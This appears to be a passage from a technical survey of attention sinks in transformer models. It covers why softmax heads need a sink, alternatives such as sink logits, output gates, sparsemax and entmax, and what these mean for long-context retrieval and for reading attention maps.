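3. At the trigger, however, the output must depend on what the ordinary tokens contain. If many of them had values close to zero, the layer would give nearly the same output for different tokens and get the average wrong.
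4. Ordinary tokens therefore cannot receive substantial weight where the output should be zero. A similar argument rules out the trigger token at later positions, which leaves only the first token.

For example, if the maximum error is 0.001 and an ordinary token receives a weight of 0.1 at a position before the trigger, its value vector can have a length of at most 0.04.

For models with several attention layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. The experiments are consistent with this. In a model with four layers and four heads per layer, some heads developed strong sinks, while at least one put almost no weight on the first token.

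ReLU attention can solve the same task without a sink. It replaces negative scores with zero and, in this version, divides the results by the number of tokens after the first. Ran-Milo constructs a layer in which every score is zero unless the current token is the trigger. If the trigger is the fourth token, tokens two to four each get a score of 1 and a weight of one third, which gives the correct average. At every other position, all the weights are zero, so the output is zero too. ReLU models trained on the task did not develop sinks either.

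The theorem concerns an artificial task, and the version for several layers leaves out the feed-forward layers found in ordinary transformers, so it does not show that every sink in a language model has this purpose. But Ran-Milo also cites another real head that, like the apostrophe head, resembles the task. This head, in Llama 2 7B, attends to various tokens in computer code but puts its weight on the first token in Wikipedia articles.

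### Exact zeros do not remove the need for a sink

Sparsemax and entmax can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, so they might seem to solve the problem. But Ran-Milo notes that the proof extends to any attention function that meets two conditions:

- The sum of the weights never falls below some fixed positive number.
- Adding a token never increases the weight of a token that was already there.

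Sparsemax and entmax meet the condition on the sum because their weights always add up to one. They also meet the condition on added tokens if α and the temperature are fixed. If a new token's score is below the threshold for a nonzero weight, the other weights don't change. If it is above, the threshold rises to keep the total at one, so the other weights fall or stay at zero.

With scores of 1, 0.6 and −0.5, the sparsemax threshold is 0.3, so adding a token with a score of 0.2 leaves the original weights at 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Adding one with a score of 0.9 instead raises the threshold to 0.5 and changes those weights to 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, prove that adding a token never increases the weights of existing tokens under entmax, a family that includes softmax and sparsemax.

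Sparsemax can therefore give zero weight to all tokens but one, so a head that should contribute nothing still needs a token whose value vector is close to zero. Exact zeros may also make a sink easier to form. If 1,000 other tokens have equal scores, softmax gives the sink 99% of the weight only when its score is about 11.5 higher than theirs. Sparsemax gives the sink all the weight when its score is 1 higher, and 1.5-entmax does so when it is 2 higher, however many other tokens there are.

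The extension does not automatically cover entmax with a variable temperature, such as Vasylenko and colleagues' ASEntmax, which multiplies the scores by a factor that depends on the length of the text. Suppose two tokens have scores of 1 and 0.6, and adding a third, irrelevant token raises the factor from 1 to 1.5. The top sparsemax weight would increase from 0.7 to 0.8, which violates the condition on added tokens. The weights would still sum to one, so a head would probably still need a sink, but the proof would have to change.

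Sinks in entmax models have been predicted, but direct measurements are needed to settle whether they develop. Vasylenko and colleagues trained language models with 420 million parameters and found that entmax predicted long texts better than softmax. Gonçalves and colleagues trained entmax language models and compared them with softmax on a range of tasks. Text prediction and task scores don't measure how much weight the first token receives.

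Testing it would also require checking tokens after the first. In the main models of Vasylenko and colleagues, half the heads have a built-in bias toward recent tokens. With entmax, this bias gives tokens beyond a certain distance a weight of exactly zero. In a long text, those heads could not use the first token as a sink and would need a closer one.

*Softpick* (2025) modifies softmax so that a head can give every token a weight of zero, and none of the heads in its models had a sink on the first token. This fits the theorem, because it matters whether the total weight can reach zero, not whether individual weights can.

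### Why the first token?

Normalization explains why a head needs a sink but not why the sink is usually the first token. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, trace this to the causal mask, which prevents tokens in a language model from attending to later ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output contains only its own value, whereas every later token normally receives a mixture of values from different tokens.

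They tested this in five trained models by forcing the sixteenth token to attend only to itself in every layer. The table shows the percentage of heads that had a sink on that token before and after the change.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | 15.1% |

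By contrast, changing the position encoded in the first token's key had little effect on the sink. The beginning-of-sequence token itself also affects where sinks form. When Kiya and colleagues moved it to position 16 in Llama 2 7B, 76% of heads had a sink on it, but 92% still had one on the token that was now first.

Another experiment separated the lack of mixing from the effect of a position attending only to itself, by giving the models a single token repeated 64 times. Every position averages identical values, so its output is unmixed even though it attends to many tokens. In Llama 3.2 3B, all positions developed the very large activations that normally accompany a sink. Inserting a different token near the start ended the effect at later positions. The pattern was consistent in three of the five models and weaker in Mistral and Pythia.

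These findings complement the normalization account. The causal mask is not enough to produce a sink, because the sigmoid models of Gu and colleagues had the same mask and almost no sinks. It isn't necessary either, since BERT and vision transformers have sinks without it. The mask probably gives the first token a distinctive state that a softmax model learns to use. All five models were trained with softmax, so the experiment shows what triggers an existing mechanism, not why training created it.

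### Massive activations

Sink tokens often have massive activations, meaning that a few entries in their hidden vectors are far larger than the rest. These entries help produce the sink because the normalization layer before attention divides the vector by its overall size. If a vector has 4,096 entries, one equal to 1,000 and the others equal to 1, normalization changes the large entry to about 64 and the others to about 0.06. The normalized vector is almost the same whatever the small entries were, so the token can have a nearly constant key that matches most queries, along with a small value.

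Sinks can form without massive activations, however. When Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra key whose value vector was zero, the sink moved to that key and the massive activations disappeared. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a gate on the value vectors removed massive activations, but the sinks remained.

Very large activations also make a model harder to quantize. Eight bits can represent 256 different numbers. If these are spread evenly from −1,000 to 1,000, they are about 8 apart, so rounding would erase the information in an ordinary activation of 1.

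### Do sinks limit mixing between tokens?

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they keep tokens distinct. Each attention layer mixes information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar. A head that puts most of its weight on a token with a small value vector adds little to this mixing.

They derive a limit on how strongly one token can influence another by adding up contributions from every path through the layers. Each contribution depends on the product of the attention weights along its path. For example, if a path has weights of 0.4 in two layers, the product is 0.16, but if a sink reduces both weights to 0.1, the product falls to 0.01. The effect compounds with depth, so deeper models and longer texts should lead to stronger sinks.

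Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In models with about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent after training on sequences of 128 tokens and much more common after training on longer ones, although the validation losses were similar. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.8 rose from 46% in the 8B model to 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. But Gu and colleagues compared five other model families and found that larger models tended to have more sinks in only one of them, Pythia.

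Barbero and colleagues also changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the effect spread. It spread much more when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token, which suggests that the sink limits mixing. But removing the token can also disrupt a model in other ways, which may explain some of the spread in Gemma. In one of their own small models, which had always seen this token first in training, removing it reduced the share of heads with a sink from 91% to almost zero and raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

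The mixing and normalization accounts are compatible. The mixing account explains why heads would contribute nothing, and the normalization account explains why they need a sink to do so. The sigmoid models predicted text about as well as the softmax models with almost no sinks, so sinks are not the only way to limit mixing.

Entmax models could help show how much the need to limit mixing explains attention sinks. Vasylenko and colleagues prove that entmax reduces the number of paths between tokens, because a path with a zero weight disappears. Entmax models might therefore need fewer sinks if the main purpose of sinks is to limit mixing, but sinks should remain common if their main purpose is to produce an output of zero.

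### Sinks that carry information

Fesser and colleagues more seriously challenge the idea that all sinks turn heads off. They distinguish sinks with a value vector close to zero from "broadcast" sinks, which have a value vector of normal size and add nearly the same vector, scaled by the attention weight, to many tokens. The attention weights look the same in both cases, but the value vectors and outputs differ.

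Both types of sink appeared in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer. Many sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. In deeper layers, other sinks had value vectors of normal length and produced nearly identical updates across the image.

Fesser and colleagues then set the value of an apparent "off" sink to zero, which had little effect on the model's final representation of the image. Replacing that value with an ordinary token's value was disruptive. Removing a broadcast sink's contribution also changed the representation. A large attention weight on an apparently uninformative token therefore doesn't prove that the head is inactive.

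Ran-Milo's theorem concerns heads that must sometimes output zero, so broadcast sinks don't contradict it, but they do limit how many sinks it can explain, at least in vision models. In a language model, the first token has less to broadcast because the causal mask prevents it from collecting information from later tokens. If it is always the same beginning-of-sequence marker, its value vector is also the same for every text. It could still add a useful constant vector, which would not count as turning the head off.

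Some heads may use the first token for more than absorbing spare weight. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a model in which several heads still gave the first token substantial weight, even though each head had a separate learned option that could absorb attention. Measuring the length of the first token's value vector in those heads would help show whether the token was adding something to the output or the heads had learned to use it as a sink instead of the separate option.

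## What changes when an attention head is allowed to attend to nothing?

The simplest remedy for attention sinks adds one to the denominator of softmax. Evan Miller proposed it in 2023 to let a head's weights sum to less than one:

weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (1 + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the tokens the head can see. Suppose ten tokens all score −6. Softmax gives each a weight of 0.1, so the total is 1. With 1 added to the denominator, the total weight is about 0.025/1.025, or 0.024, because the ten exponentials sum to about 0.025. The head therefore contributes almost nothing. If the ten tokens all scored 6 instead, the total would be about 0.9998, nearly the same as under softmax.

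Adding one to the softmax denominator has the same effect as adding a token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zeros. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) calls this extra token a phantom. When no real token is useful, a head can put its weight on the phantom, so it doesn't need a real token as a sink.

The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released with open weights in 2025, use a learned version called a sink logit. Each head learns a number b, and exp(b) replaces the 1 in the denominator. A higher b reduces the weight tokens get for the same scores. If b is 4, a single token needs a score of 4 to get half the weight. Wang found that in gpt-oss-20b, b averages between 1.1 and 4.1, depending on the layer.

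### A sink logit is a gate

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, prove that attention with a sink logit equals ordinary softmax attention multiplied by a sigmoid gate. Let S be the sum of the exponentials of the real tokens' scores. The proof takes three steps:

1. Softmax gives token i a weight of exp(sᵢ)/S. The sink logit changes this to exp(sᵢ)/(S + exp(b)).
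2. The sink logit therefore multiplies every softmax weight by the same factor, S/(S + exp(b)).
3. Dividing the top and bottom of this factor by S gives 1/(1 + exp(b − log S)), which is the sigmoid of log S − b.

For the ten tokens that score −6, log S is about −3.70. With b = 0, the gate is the sigmoid of −3.70, which is again 0.024.

The gate compares log S, the combined score of all the tokens, with a learned threshold. Log S is the attention counterpart of the logit level that softmax discards at the output layer. Gollapudi and colleagues describe the gate as open when the scores are concentrated and closed when they are diffuse. But log S also grows with the number of tokens, so a long text can open the gate without containing anything relevant. For example, if 10,000 tokens all score −6, their exponentials sum to about 24.8, and the gate is 0.96.

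*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same identity and extends it to ordinary softmax. If the first token has a value vector close to zero and receives a weight of 0.9, the head's output is about 0.1 times the weighted average of the other tokens' values. An ordinary sink is therefore also a gate, with the first token's score as its threshold. Unlike b, that score depends on the query.

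When a head attends to nothing by putting its weight on the first token, most queries have to point towards that token's key, and the keys of other tokens have to point away from it. Fu and colleagues plotted queries and keys from several models in two dimensions and found this split in ordinary softmax models. In models with sink logits or explicit gates, the vectors were more spread out. They argue that this spread helps a head distinguish between relevant tokens in long texts, but a two-dimensional plot can't establish that by itself.

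### Attention without normalization

Other designs replace softmax with a function that has no fixed total, such as sigmoid attention, which weights each token separately, or ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero. Softpick, a rectified softmax, subtracts 1 from each exponential before normalizing:

weightᵢ = max(exp(sᵢ) − 1, 0) / (|exp(s₁) − 1| + … + |exp(sₙ) − 1|)

A token with a negative score gets no weight but still adds to the denominator, so it reduces the weight of the others. For scores of 1, 0 and −6, the weights are about 0.63, 0 and 0. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

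The table shows the total weight of ten tokens with equal scores.

| Function | All scores −6 | All scores 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1 | 1 |
| Softmax with an added one | 0.024 | 0.9998 |
| Sigmoid | 0.025 | 9.98 |
| ReLU, divided by the number of tokens | 0 | 6 |
| Softpick | 0 | 1 |

All the alternatives let the total attention weight approach or reach zero, so they don't meet the condition in Ran-Milo's proof that the total must stay above some positive number. They differ more when many tokens have high scores. Adding one to the softmax denominator or using Softpick still limits the total to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others, whereas sigmoid and ReLU allow the total to become large.

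Large total weights can disrupt training. Scores usually start close to zero, and the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so the weights on 1,000 tokens would initially add up to about 500. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* identifies controlling these large early outputs as crucial. Subtracting the logarithm of the text's length from every score is one way to do this, and it brings the starting total close to 1. With suitable normalization, sigmoid attention matched softmax on language, vision and speech tasks. An optimized implementation also ran 17% faster than FlashAttention-2 in tests of the attention operation alone on H100 chips.

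### Gates on a head's output

An output gate keeps softmax but multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1. The network computes this number by applying a sigmoid to a learned function of the current token's vector. If the gate is 0.02, the head contributes almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. The softmax weights still sum to one, as Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affine-Scaled Attention*.

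*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* compares more than 30 variants, mainly using a model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token, trained on 400 billion tokens. Adding one gate per head reduced the average perplexity from 6.026 to 5.792 and added only 1.6 million parameters. A separate gate for every entry of each head's output reduced it to 5.761, which lowers the loss by about 0.045 relative to the ungated baseline. Adding 201 million parameters as extra heads instead gave a perplexity of 5.953, so the gain did not come from size alone.

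The gates also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, doubling the maximum learning rate raised perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without gates, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with them. In a longer run on one trillion tokens, the model without gates failed to train at the higher rate, while the gated model achieved its best result at that rate. Gating also nearly eliminated sudden jumps in the loss.

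In the model without gates, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer. With gates, these figures fell to 4.8% and 4%. Each head needs its own gate for this. When all heads shared the same gate values, the first token still received 30.1%, according to the summary in Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*

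Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce the effect of gates on sinks in their models, which had only about a million parameters. They removed almost all of the sink by changing the training objective but not the architecture. They caution that such small models don't predict what happens at full scale, so their results are weak evidence against the larger experiments. But the results do suggest that a gate's effect depends on whether switching heads off helps with the training task.

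Gates also remove only some kinds of sink. Fesser and colleagues added gates to vision transformers and found that the sinks with near-zero value vectors disappeared, but broadcast sinks, which send the same information to many tokens, became more common. Registers, which are extra learned tokens, moved sinks to new positions without removing either kind. Combining gates with a separate route for sharing information across the image gave the best results on detailed image tasks.

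By 2026, some major open-weight models used sink logits and others used output gates. Fu and colleagues list gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 as using sink logits, and Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as using output gates. Llama 3 and the original Qwen3 use ordinary softmax. The 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 has output gates on the 24 of its 93 layers that use softmax attention. The other 69 use linear attention, which stores earlier text in a fixed-size summary. Rizwan and colleagues note that Kimi K3's technical report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks.

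Giving attention heads an explicit way to switch off does not make models use them more evenly. Fu and colleagues measured the average gate value of each head in Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next. In all three, some gates were usually open and many others were almost always closed.

### Abstention and noise filtering

Researchers have explained the benefit of gates in several ways, including extra nonlinearity, sparser outputs and the removal of sinks. Wang argues that these explanations differ because gates can serve two separate functions. Abstention lets a head contribute nothing when no token is relevant, and noise filtering suppresses unwanted content in the value vectors that the head reads.

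Attention heads need to filter noise because of superposition. Features have overlapping directions, so a value vector can carry interference from features unrelated to the head's task. Averaging the value vectors passes on this interference along with the useful content. A nonlinear function, such as a gate that closes below a threshold, can remove some of the interference.

A gate on the value vectors can change both the relative weights of the tokens and their total. Suppose three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their value vectors have gates of 1, 0.5 and 0. The effective weights are 0.5, 0.15 and 0, which sum to 0.65. The first token's share of the total has risen from 50% to 77%, and the total has fallen by 35%.

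To separate these effects, Wang trained models of four sizes, from 10 million to 350 million parameters, on educational web text. Some had a sink logit, which lets a head abstain without filtering. Others had a projection gate, which multiplies each value vector by the sigmoid of a learned linear function of that vector, or a simpler norm gate, which uses only the vector's length. Still others combined a sink logit with one of the gates.

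The table shows how much each change reduced the validation loss. Each figure is an average over three pairs of training runs, followed by its standard error. The two runs in a pair used the same random seed and the same data in the same order.

| Change | 10M | 50M | 124M | 350M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink logit alone | 0.0185 ± 0.0033 | 0.0068 ± 0.0003 | 0.0052 ± 0.0025 | 0.0103 ± 0.0084 |
| Norm gate alone | 0.0037 ± 0.0026 | 0.0069 ± 0.0008 | 0.0059 ± 0.0012 | not trained |
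| Projection gate alone | 0.0113 ± 0.0029 | 0.0094 ± 0.0011 | 0.0091 ± 0.0011 | not trained |
| Sink logit and projection gate | 0.0221 ± 0.0029 | 0.0133 ± 0.0018 | 0.0106 ± 0.0022 | 0.0193 ± 0.0057 |
| Norm gate added to sink logit | −0.0008 ± 0.0013 | 0.0030 ± 0.0009 | 0.0036 ± 0.0006 | 0.0084 ± 0.0039 |
| Projection gate added to sink logit | 0.0036 ± 0.0008 | 0.0065 ± 0.0016 | 0.0054 ± 0.0012 | 0.0089 ± 0.0027 |

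The improvements are small. Even the best combination reduced the loss by less than 1% compared with ordinary softmax models, which had losses of 4.21 at the smallest size and 3.03 at the largest. At 350 million parameters, it lowered perplexity from about 20.7 to 20.3. Wang tested accuracy on standard tasks at 124 million parameters and found differences no larger than the variation between training runs.

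The benefits of the sink logit and the projection gate mostly add up, which suggests that they are separate. At 124 million parameters, the sink logit alone improved the loss by 0.0052, the projection gate alone by 0.0091, and the two together by 0.0106. If both provided the same benefit, combining them would improve the loss no more than the projection gate alone.

Wang concludes that in the smallest models nearly all of the benefit comes from abstention, while in the largest about half comes from filtering. The growth in filtering's share with model size is fairly clear, but the equal split at 350 million parameters is not. The sink logit improved results by 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026 in the three runs at that size, so the average comes mostly from one run.

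The phantom's share of attention rose from 12% at 10 million parameters to 54% at 350 million, but the benefit to the loss did not grow correspondingly. Wang suggests that larger softmax models approximate abstention better by forming stronger sinks, so adding the sink logit improves them less.

The phantom's lack of a value vector matters. In the 10-million-parameter models, Wang also tried an extra learned token whose value vector could be anything. It improved the loss by only 0.0025 ± 0.0041, compared with 0.0160 ± 0.0027 for the phantom.

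### Why a gate on the values leaves the sink in place

At 124 million parameters, the ordinary softmax model put 6.0% of its attention on the first token, whose value vector was 0.42 times as long as those of later tokens. With a sink logit, the first token received 0.5% of the attention and its value vector had a normal length. With a projection gate alone, the first token received 7.1% and its value vector also had a normal length, but the gate was closed, so the head still read almost nothing from that token.

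An attention sink remains when each token's gate is computed only from its value vector, because the gate is then the same for every query. Suppose a head should copy a name when the current token is a verb and do nothing when it is a comma. The gate on the name must be open for the verb, so it is also open for the comma. Since the softmax weights sum to one, the head can do nothing at the comma only by putting its weight on another token, the sink, whose gate is closed for every query. A sink logit or an output gate removes the need for such a token because its effect can differ between the verb and the comma.

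The production model gpt-oss-20b behaves much like Wang's models with sink logits. On passages from Wikipedia, its phantoms received 48% of the attention in layers limited to nearby tokens and 34% in the twelve layers that cover the whole text. Six of those twelve still put 9% to 17% of their attention on the first token, but that token's value vector was at least as long as usual, so attending to it did not switch the heads off.

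### Testing the filter with added noise

To test whether the gates remove interference, Wang also took the shortest quarter of the value vectors in each head and added to each one part of a value vector from an unrelated text. The table shows the results for the models with 124 million parameters. The noise level is the length of the added vector relative to the median length of the head's value vectors.

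| Model | Attention on the corrupted vectors | Rise in loss, noise 0.4 | Rise in loss, noise 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 36% | 0.110 | 2.63 |
| Sink logit | 20% | 0.021 | 0.13 |
| Norm gate | 44% | 0.042 | 4.40 |
| Projection gate | 22% | 0.029 | 0.26 |
| Sink logit and projection gate | 19% | 0.020 | 0.18 |

The model with a sink logit was more robust because it put less attention weight on the corrupted vectors. The norm gate put more weight on them than ordinary softmax did, yet moderate noise harmed it less, which is good evidence that the gate was filtering. It failed under stronger noise, which made the short vectors long enough to pass. The projection gate was similarly vulnerable to noise in the direction it had learned to let through.

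These tests used artificial noise and one training run per design. They show that gates can remove interference, but not how much of the improvement in ordinary training comes from removing it. Wang acknowledges that measuring loss can't separate the removal of interference from other uses of the gate.

In another experiment, Wang applied the norm gate to the attention weights, then renormalized them to sum to one. During training, the gates opened almost completely and the loss did not measurably improve. The gate's benefit therefore seems to depend on being able to remove weight, rather than only move it between tokens.

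### Can a head's total weight indicate uncertainty?

With a sink logit, a low total weight on real tokens might indicate that no token was relevant to a head. If the heads that look up facts in a document all had totals near zero, a system could warn the user that the answer has no support in the text. Standard softmax attention can't provide this signal directly, because its weights on real tokens always sum to 1.

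A low total might not be a useful warning. A head may abstain because its specialty doesn't apply, as when a head for computer code processes ordinary prose. On ordinary text, between a third and a half of all attention in gpt-oss-20b goes to the phantoms, so abstention is routine. To be useful, the total would probably have to come from particular heads whose role is known.

The total weight on real tokens may also vary too little between queries. Bae and colleagues computed this total for each query and averaged it over heads. With sink logits, the averages stayed within a limited range. Averaging may have hidden larger differences, since one head's total can fall while another's rises.

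Their own method, affine-scaled attention, produced a much wider range. It multiplies the softmax weights by a factor α that depends on the current token, then adds (ᾱ − α)/N to each of the N weights, where ᾱ is a running average of α. But for a query that sees all N tokens, the scaled weights sum to α and the additions sum to ᾱ − α, so the total is ᾱ for any token. If the code follows the printed formula, the wider range must come from queries that see only part of the text, and the total would partly reflect a token's position.

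Long-context retrieval is a natural test because the model has to find one relevant document among many. Gollapudi and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read up to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, and output the code of the one that answers a question. On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, the model was right 95.8% of the time with 500 documents but 0.2% of the time with 10,000.

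A sink logit raised the last figure only to 2.5%. Multiplying the scores by a learned constant and by the logarithm of the number of documents, which makes softmax sharper in longer texts, raised it to 16.5%. For these results, the sink logit's gate was active only during training. Switching it on during the test raised the 2.5% to 2.8%.

Internal measurements suggest why a gate could miss this kind of failure. In one important layer of the model without a sink logit, the right document's contribution fell from 91% of the output's length to 1% as the collection grew. The whole output shrank by only 36% because content from the wrong documents replaced the right document's content. In the model trained with a sink logit, the right document's highest score fell by 9.6 in that layer's retrieval heads, while the combined score of the other documents fell by only 1.5. The gate depends on the combined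 score of all documents, so wrong documents can keep it open.

The study measured whether the model found the right document, but not whether total attention weight predicted the model's mistakes. A direct test would be to give the model questions with and without the passage that answers them, then check whether the retrieval heads' total attention weight separates the two cases better than the entropy of the output probabilities does.

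The closest test of attention as an error signal uses ordinary softmax models. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) calculated how much attention each token received from later tokens. They then trained a simple classifier to recognize false answers from the highest values in every head. Across four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven sets of questions, the classifier had an AUROC between about 0.76 and 0.90. It did better than six other attention-based methods in 23 of 28 comparisons, usually by a small margin.

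This shows that attention patterns contain information about errors, but it isn't evidence that abstaining heads reveal them. The classifier relied mainly on sinks that appeared to have long value vectors, and attending to such sinks adds something to the output. Binkowski and colleagues describe the relationship as a correlation and suggest changing the sinks to see whether false answers become less common. Their comparison also leaves out the model's output probabilities, so it doesn't show whether attention patterns contain information about errors that those probabilities lack.

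Removing sinks does not necessarily make a model's output probabilities better calibrated. The studies of sink logits and gates measured loss, accuracy, stability and attention, but not calibration, and a slightly lower loss can come from predictions that are more accurate but just as overconfident. The output layer still applies ordinary softmax to the final logits, and developers still train the model with one-hot targets and rewards for correct answers, both of which can make it overconfident.

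## Are attention weights easier to read without softmax?

People often use attention maps, which show how much weight each token gets, to find out which words influenced a model's output. Suppose a classifier labels the review "The plot was not good" as negative, and its last attention head gives "good" a weight of 0.9 and each of the other four words 0.025. This map is easy to read because one word stands out, but it is faithful only if "good" had by far the most influence on the label. An earlier layer may have copied information about "not" into the vector for "good", in which case the label depends on both words.

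Faithfulness is hard to measure, partly because researchers define it in different ways. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction changes after deleting the highlighted words, and sufficiency measures how much it changes if only those words remain. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and either is enough for a positive label, a map that highlights only "superb" does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that such measures can give their best scores to opposite explanations of the same output.

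How well attention matches causal effect can also differ between settings. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) tested the attention of a fake-speech detector by intervening on the network. Attention correlated with causal effect at 0.62 in one scenario, but in another the correlation was −0.28 and not statistically significant. In the second scenario, one branch of the network consistently received attention even though removing it reduced the detector's error.

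### Weight spreads as the text grows

Softmax gives every token some weight, so many irrelevant tokens can together outweigh a relevant one. If the relevant token's score is 5 higher than all the others, it gets a weight of 0.60 among 100 other tokens but only 0.015 among 10,000. A heatmap of the attention weights for the longer text would be almost uniformly pale.

Vasylenko and colleagues prove that if the scores stay within a fixed range and the temperature is constant, the entropy of softmax weights, divided by its maximum of log n for n tokens, approaches 1 as the text grows. Entmax can prevent this by giving some tokens exactly zero weight. If only 100 of 10,000 tokens have any weight, the ratio is at most 0.5. But entmax still spreads its weight evenly when all the scores are equal. *DashAttention* (2026) notes that applying softmax to only the k highest scores also prevents spreading.

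Vasylenko and colleagues compared four kinds of attention on texts much longer than those used in training. SSMax is softmax with scores multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. ASEntmax is entmax with a more flexible factor that also depends on the head and the current token. In the lookup task, small models trained on 64-token texts match keys to values. The other two tests used language models trained on 2,048-token texts.

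| Attention | Lookup accuracy, 16,384 tokens | Lookup accuracy, 65,536 tokens | Finding a passkey, 16K tokens | Perplexity on scientific papers, 16K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2% | 3.0% | 0.8% | 12.71 |
| SSMax | 90.6% | 26.7% | 75.2% | 12.31 |
| 1.5-entmax | 66.8% | 9.3% | 1.2% | 10.07 |
| ASEntmax | 99.0% | 95.3% | 97.4% | 10.01 |

Entmax alone produced nearly all the improvement in perplexity, but it barely improved retrieval without the adjustable factor. One reason is that the gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to widen as a text grows, so entmax with a fixed temperature becomes too selective and may exclude tokens that matter. A compact map can therefore come from a head that has excluded the relevant token. These tests measure how well a model uses a long text, but they don't measure whether its attention weights explain its answers.

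### Weight is not contribution

Attention sinks also make attention weights harder to read, because they receive much of the weight but often add almost nothing to the output. Ran-Milo lists distorted interpretability analyses among the practical problems that sinks cause.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose correcting each token's weight by multiplying it by the length of the vector the token contributes. This vector is the token's value after the head's output matrix transforms it. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 scores 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 scores 0.2. The second token contributes more, although a map of the weights would show the opposite.

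They applied the correction to the language model BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's heads put large weights on the separator token, but the token's corrected contribution was small. Across heads and passages, the separator's weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two tended to cancel out. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. The correction also showed that BERT gives common words shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its weight, so a map of weights alone would not show this effect.

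Translation provides a test with known answers, because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English one. Kobayashi and colleagues trained five German-to-English transformers and matched words using either the weights or the corrected values. In the best layer, the correction reduced the average alignment error from 29.8% to 25.0%. Two dedicated word-alignment programs had errors of 28.4% and 21.0%.

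These figures depend on pairing each map with the English word the model had just read. When each map was paired with the word the model was about to produce, the lowest errors were 47.7% and 41.4%. A reader can therefore misread even a corrected map by pairing it with the wrong word.

The correction also ignores the direction of the vectors. If two tokens contribute (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each vector has a length of 1, but together they add nothing to the output.

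### Registers in vision models

Vision transformers treat each patch of an image as a token. Su and colleagues describe sinks on background patches in these models, and such sinks can put bright spots in the sky on an attention map for a photograph of a dog. Registers can serve as the sinks instead, and the map can leave them out because they don't correspond to any part of the image.

Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its weight to a patch of sky, 0.3 to the dog and 0.1 to everything else. If the 0.6 moves to a register, a rescaled map of the remaining weights gives the dog 0.75. This map is easier to read, and it is more faithful if the register's value vector is close to zero. But Fesser and colleagues found that registers can take over broadcast sinks, and the rescaled map then leaves out something that influenced the output. Checking the length of the register's value vector would help tell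 the two cases apart.

### Compact maps and specialized heads

Supporters of sparse attention have argued from the start that it is easier to interpret. Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax attention on natural language inference, the task of deciding how one sentence's meaning relates to another's. It performed about as well as softmax and focused on fewer words. Peters and colleagues state that entmax attention improves interpretability without reducing accuracy, but their results on inflecting words are mixed. With a softmax output layer and plenty of training data, replacing softmax attention with sparsemax lowered accuracy from 93.15% to 90.98%. With a 1.5-entmax output layer, the choice of attention function made little difference to accuracy.

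The most detailed evidence comes from *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (Correia, Niculae and Martins, 2019), in which each head in a translation model learned its own value of α between 1 (softmax) and 2 (sparsemax). Most heads first moved towards softmax, but after about a thousand training steps some reversed and became very sparse. The learned values raised the English-to-German BLEU score from 26.02 to 26.93, with smaller gains in three other translation directions, but training ran at 75% of the speed of softmax.

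Correia and colleagues then looked for heads with recognizable roles. Some attend to the previous token, others combine the pieces of a word that the tokenizer has split, and one links question words to the question mark. The table shows how much weight such heads put on the expected tokens.

| Role | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Learned α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token (median) | 93.5% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
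| Pieces of the same word (best head) | 80% or less | 85.6% | 89.8% |
| Question mark | 98.5% | 97.0% | 99.5% |

Sparsity made the word-merging heads noticeably easier to identify, but the other two roles were already clear with softmax. In the adaptive model, the question-mark head learned an α of 1.05, which is almost softmax. Correia and colleagues say they mainly studied how heads behave, not how to explain individual predictions. A reader who knows that a head merges word pieces still doesn't know why the model chose a particular translation.

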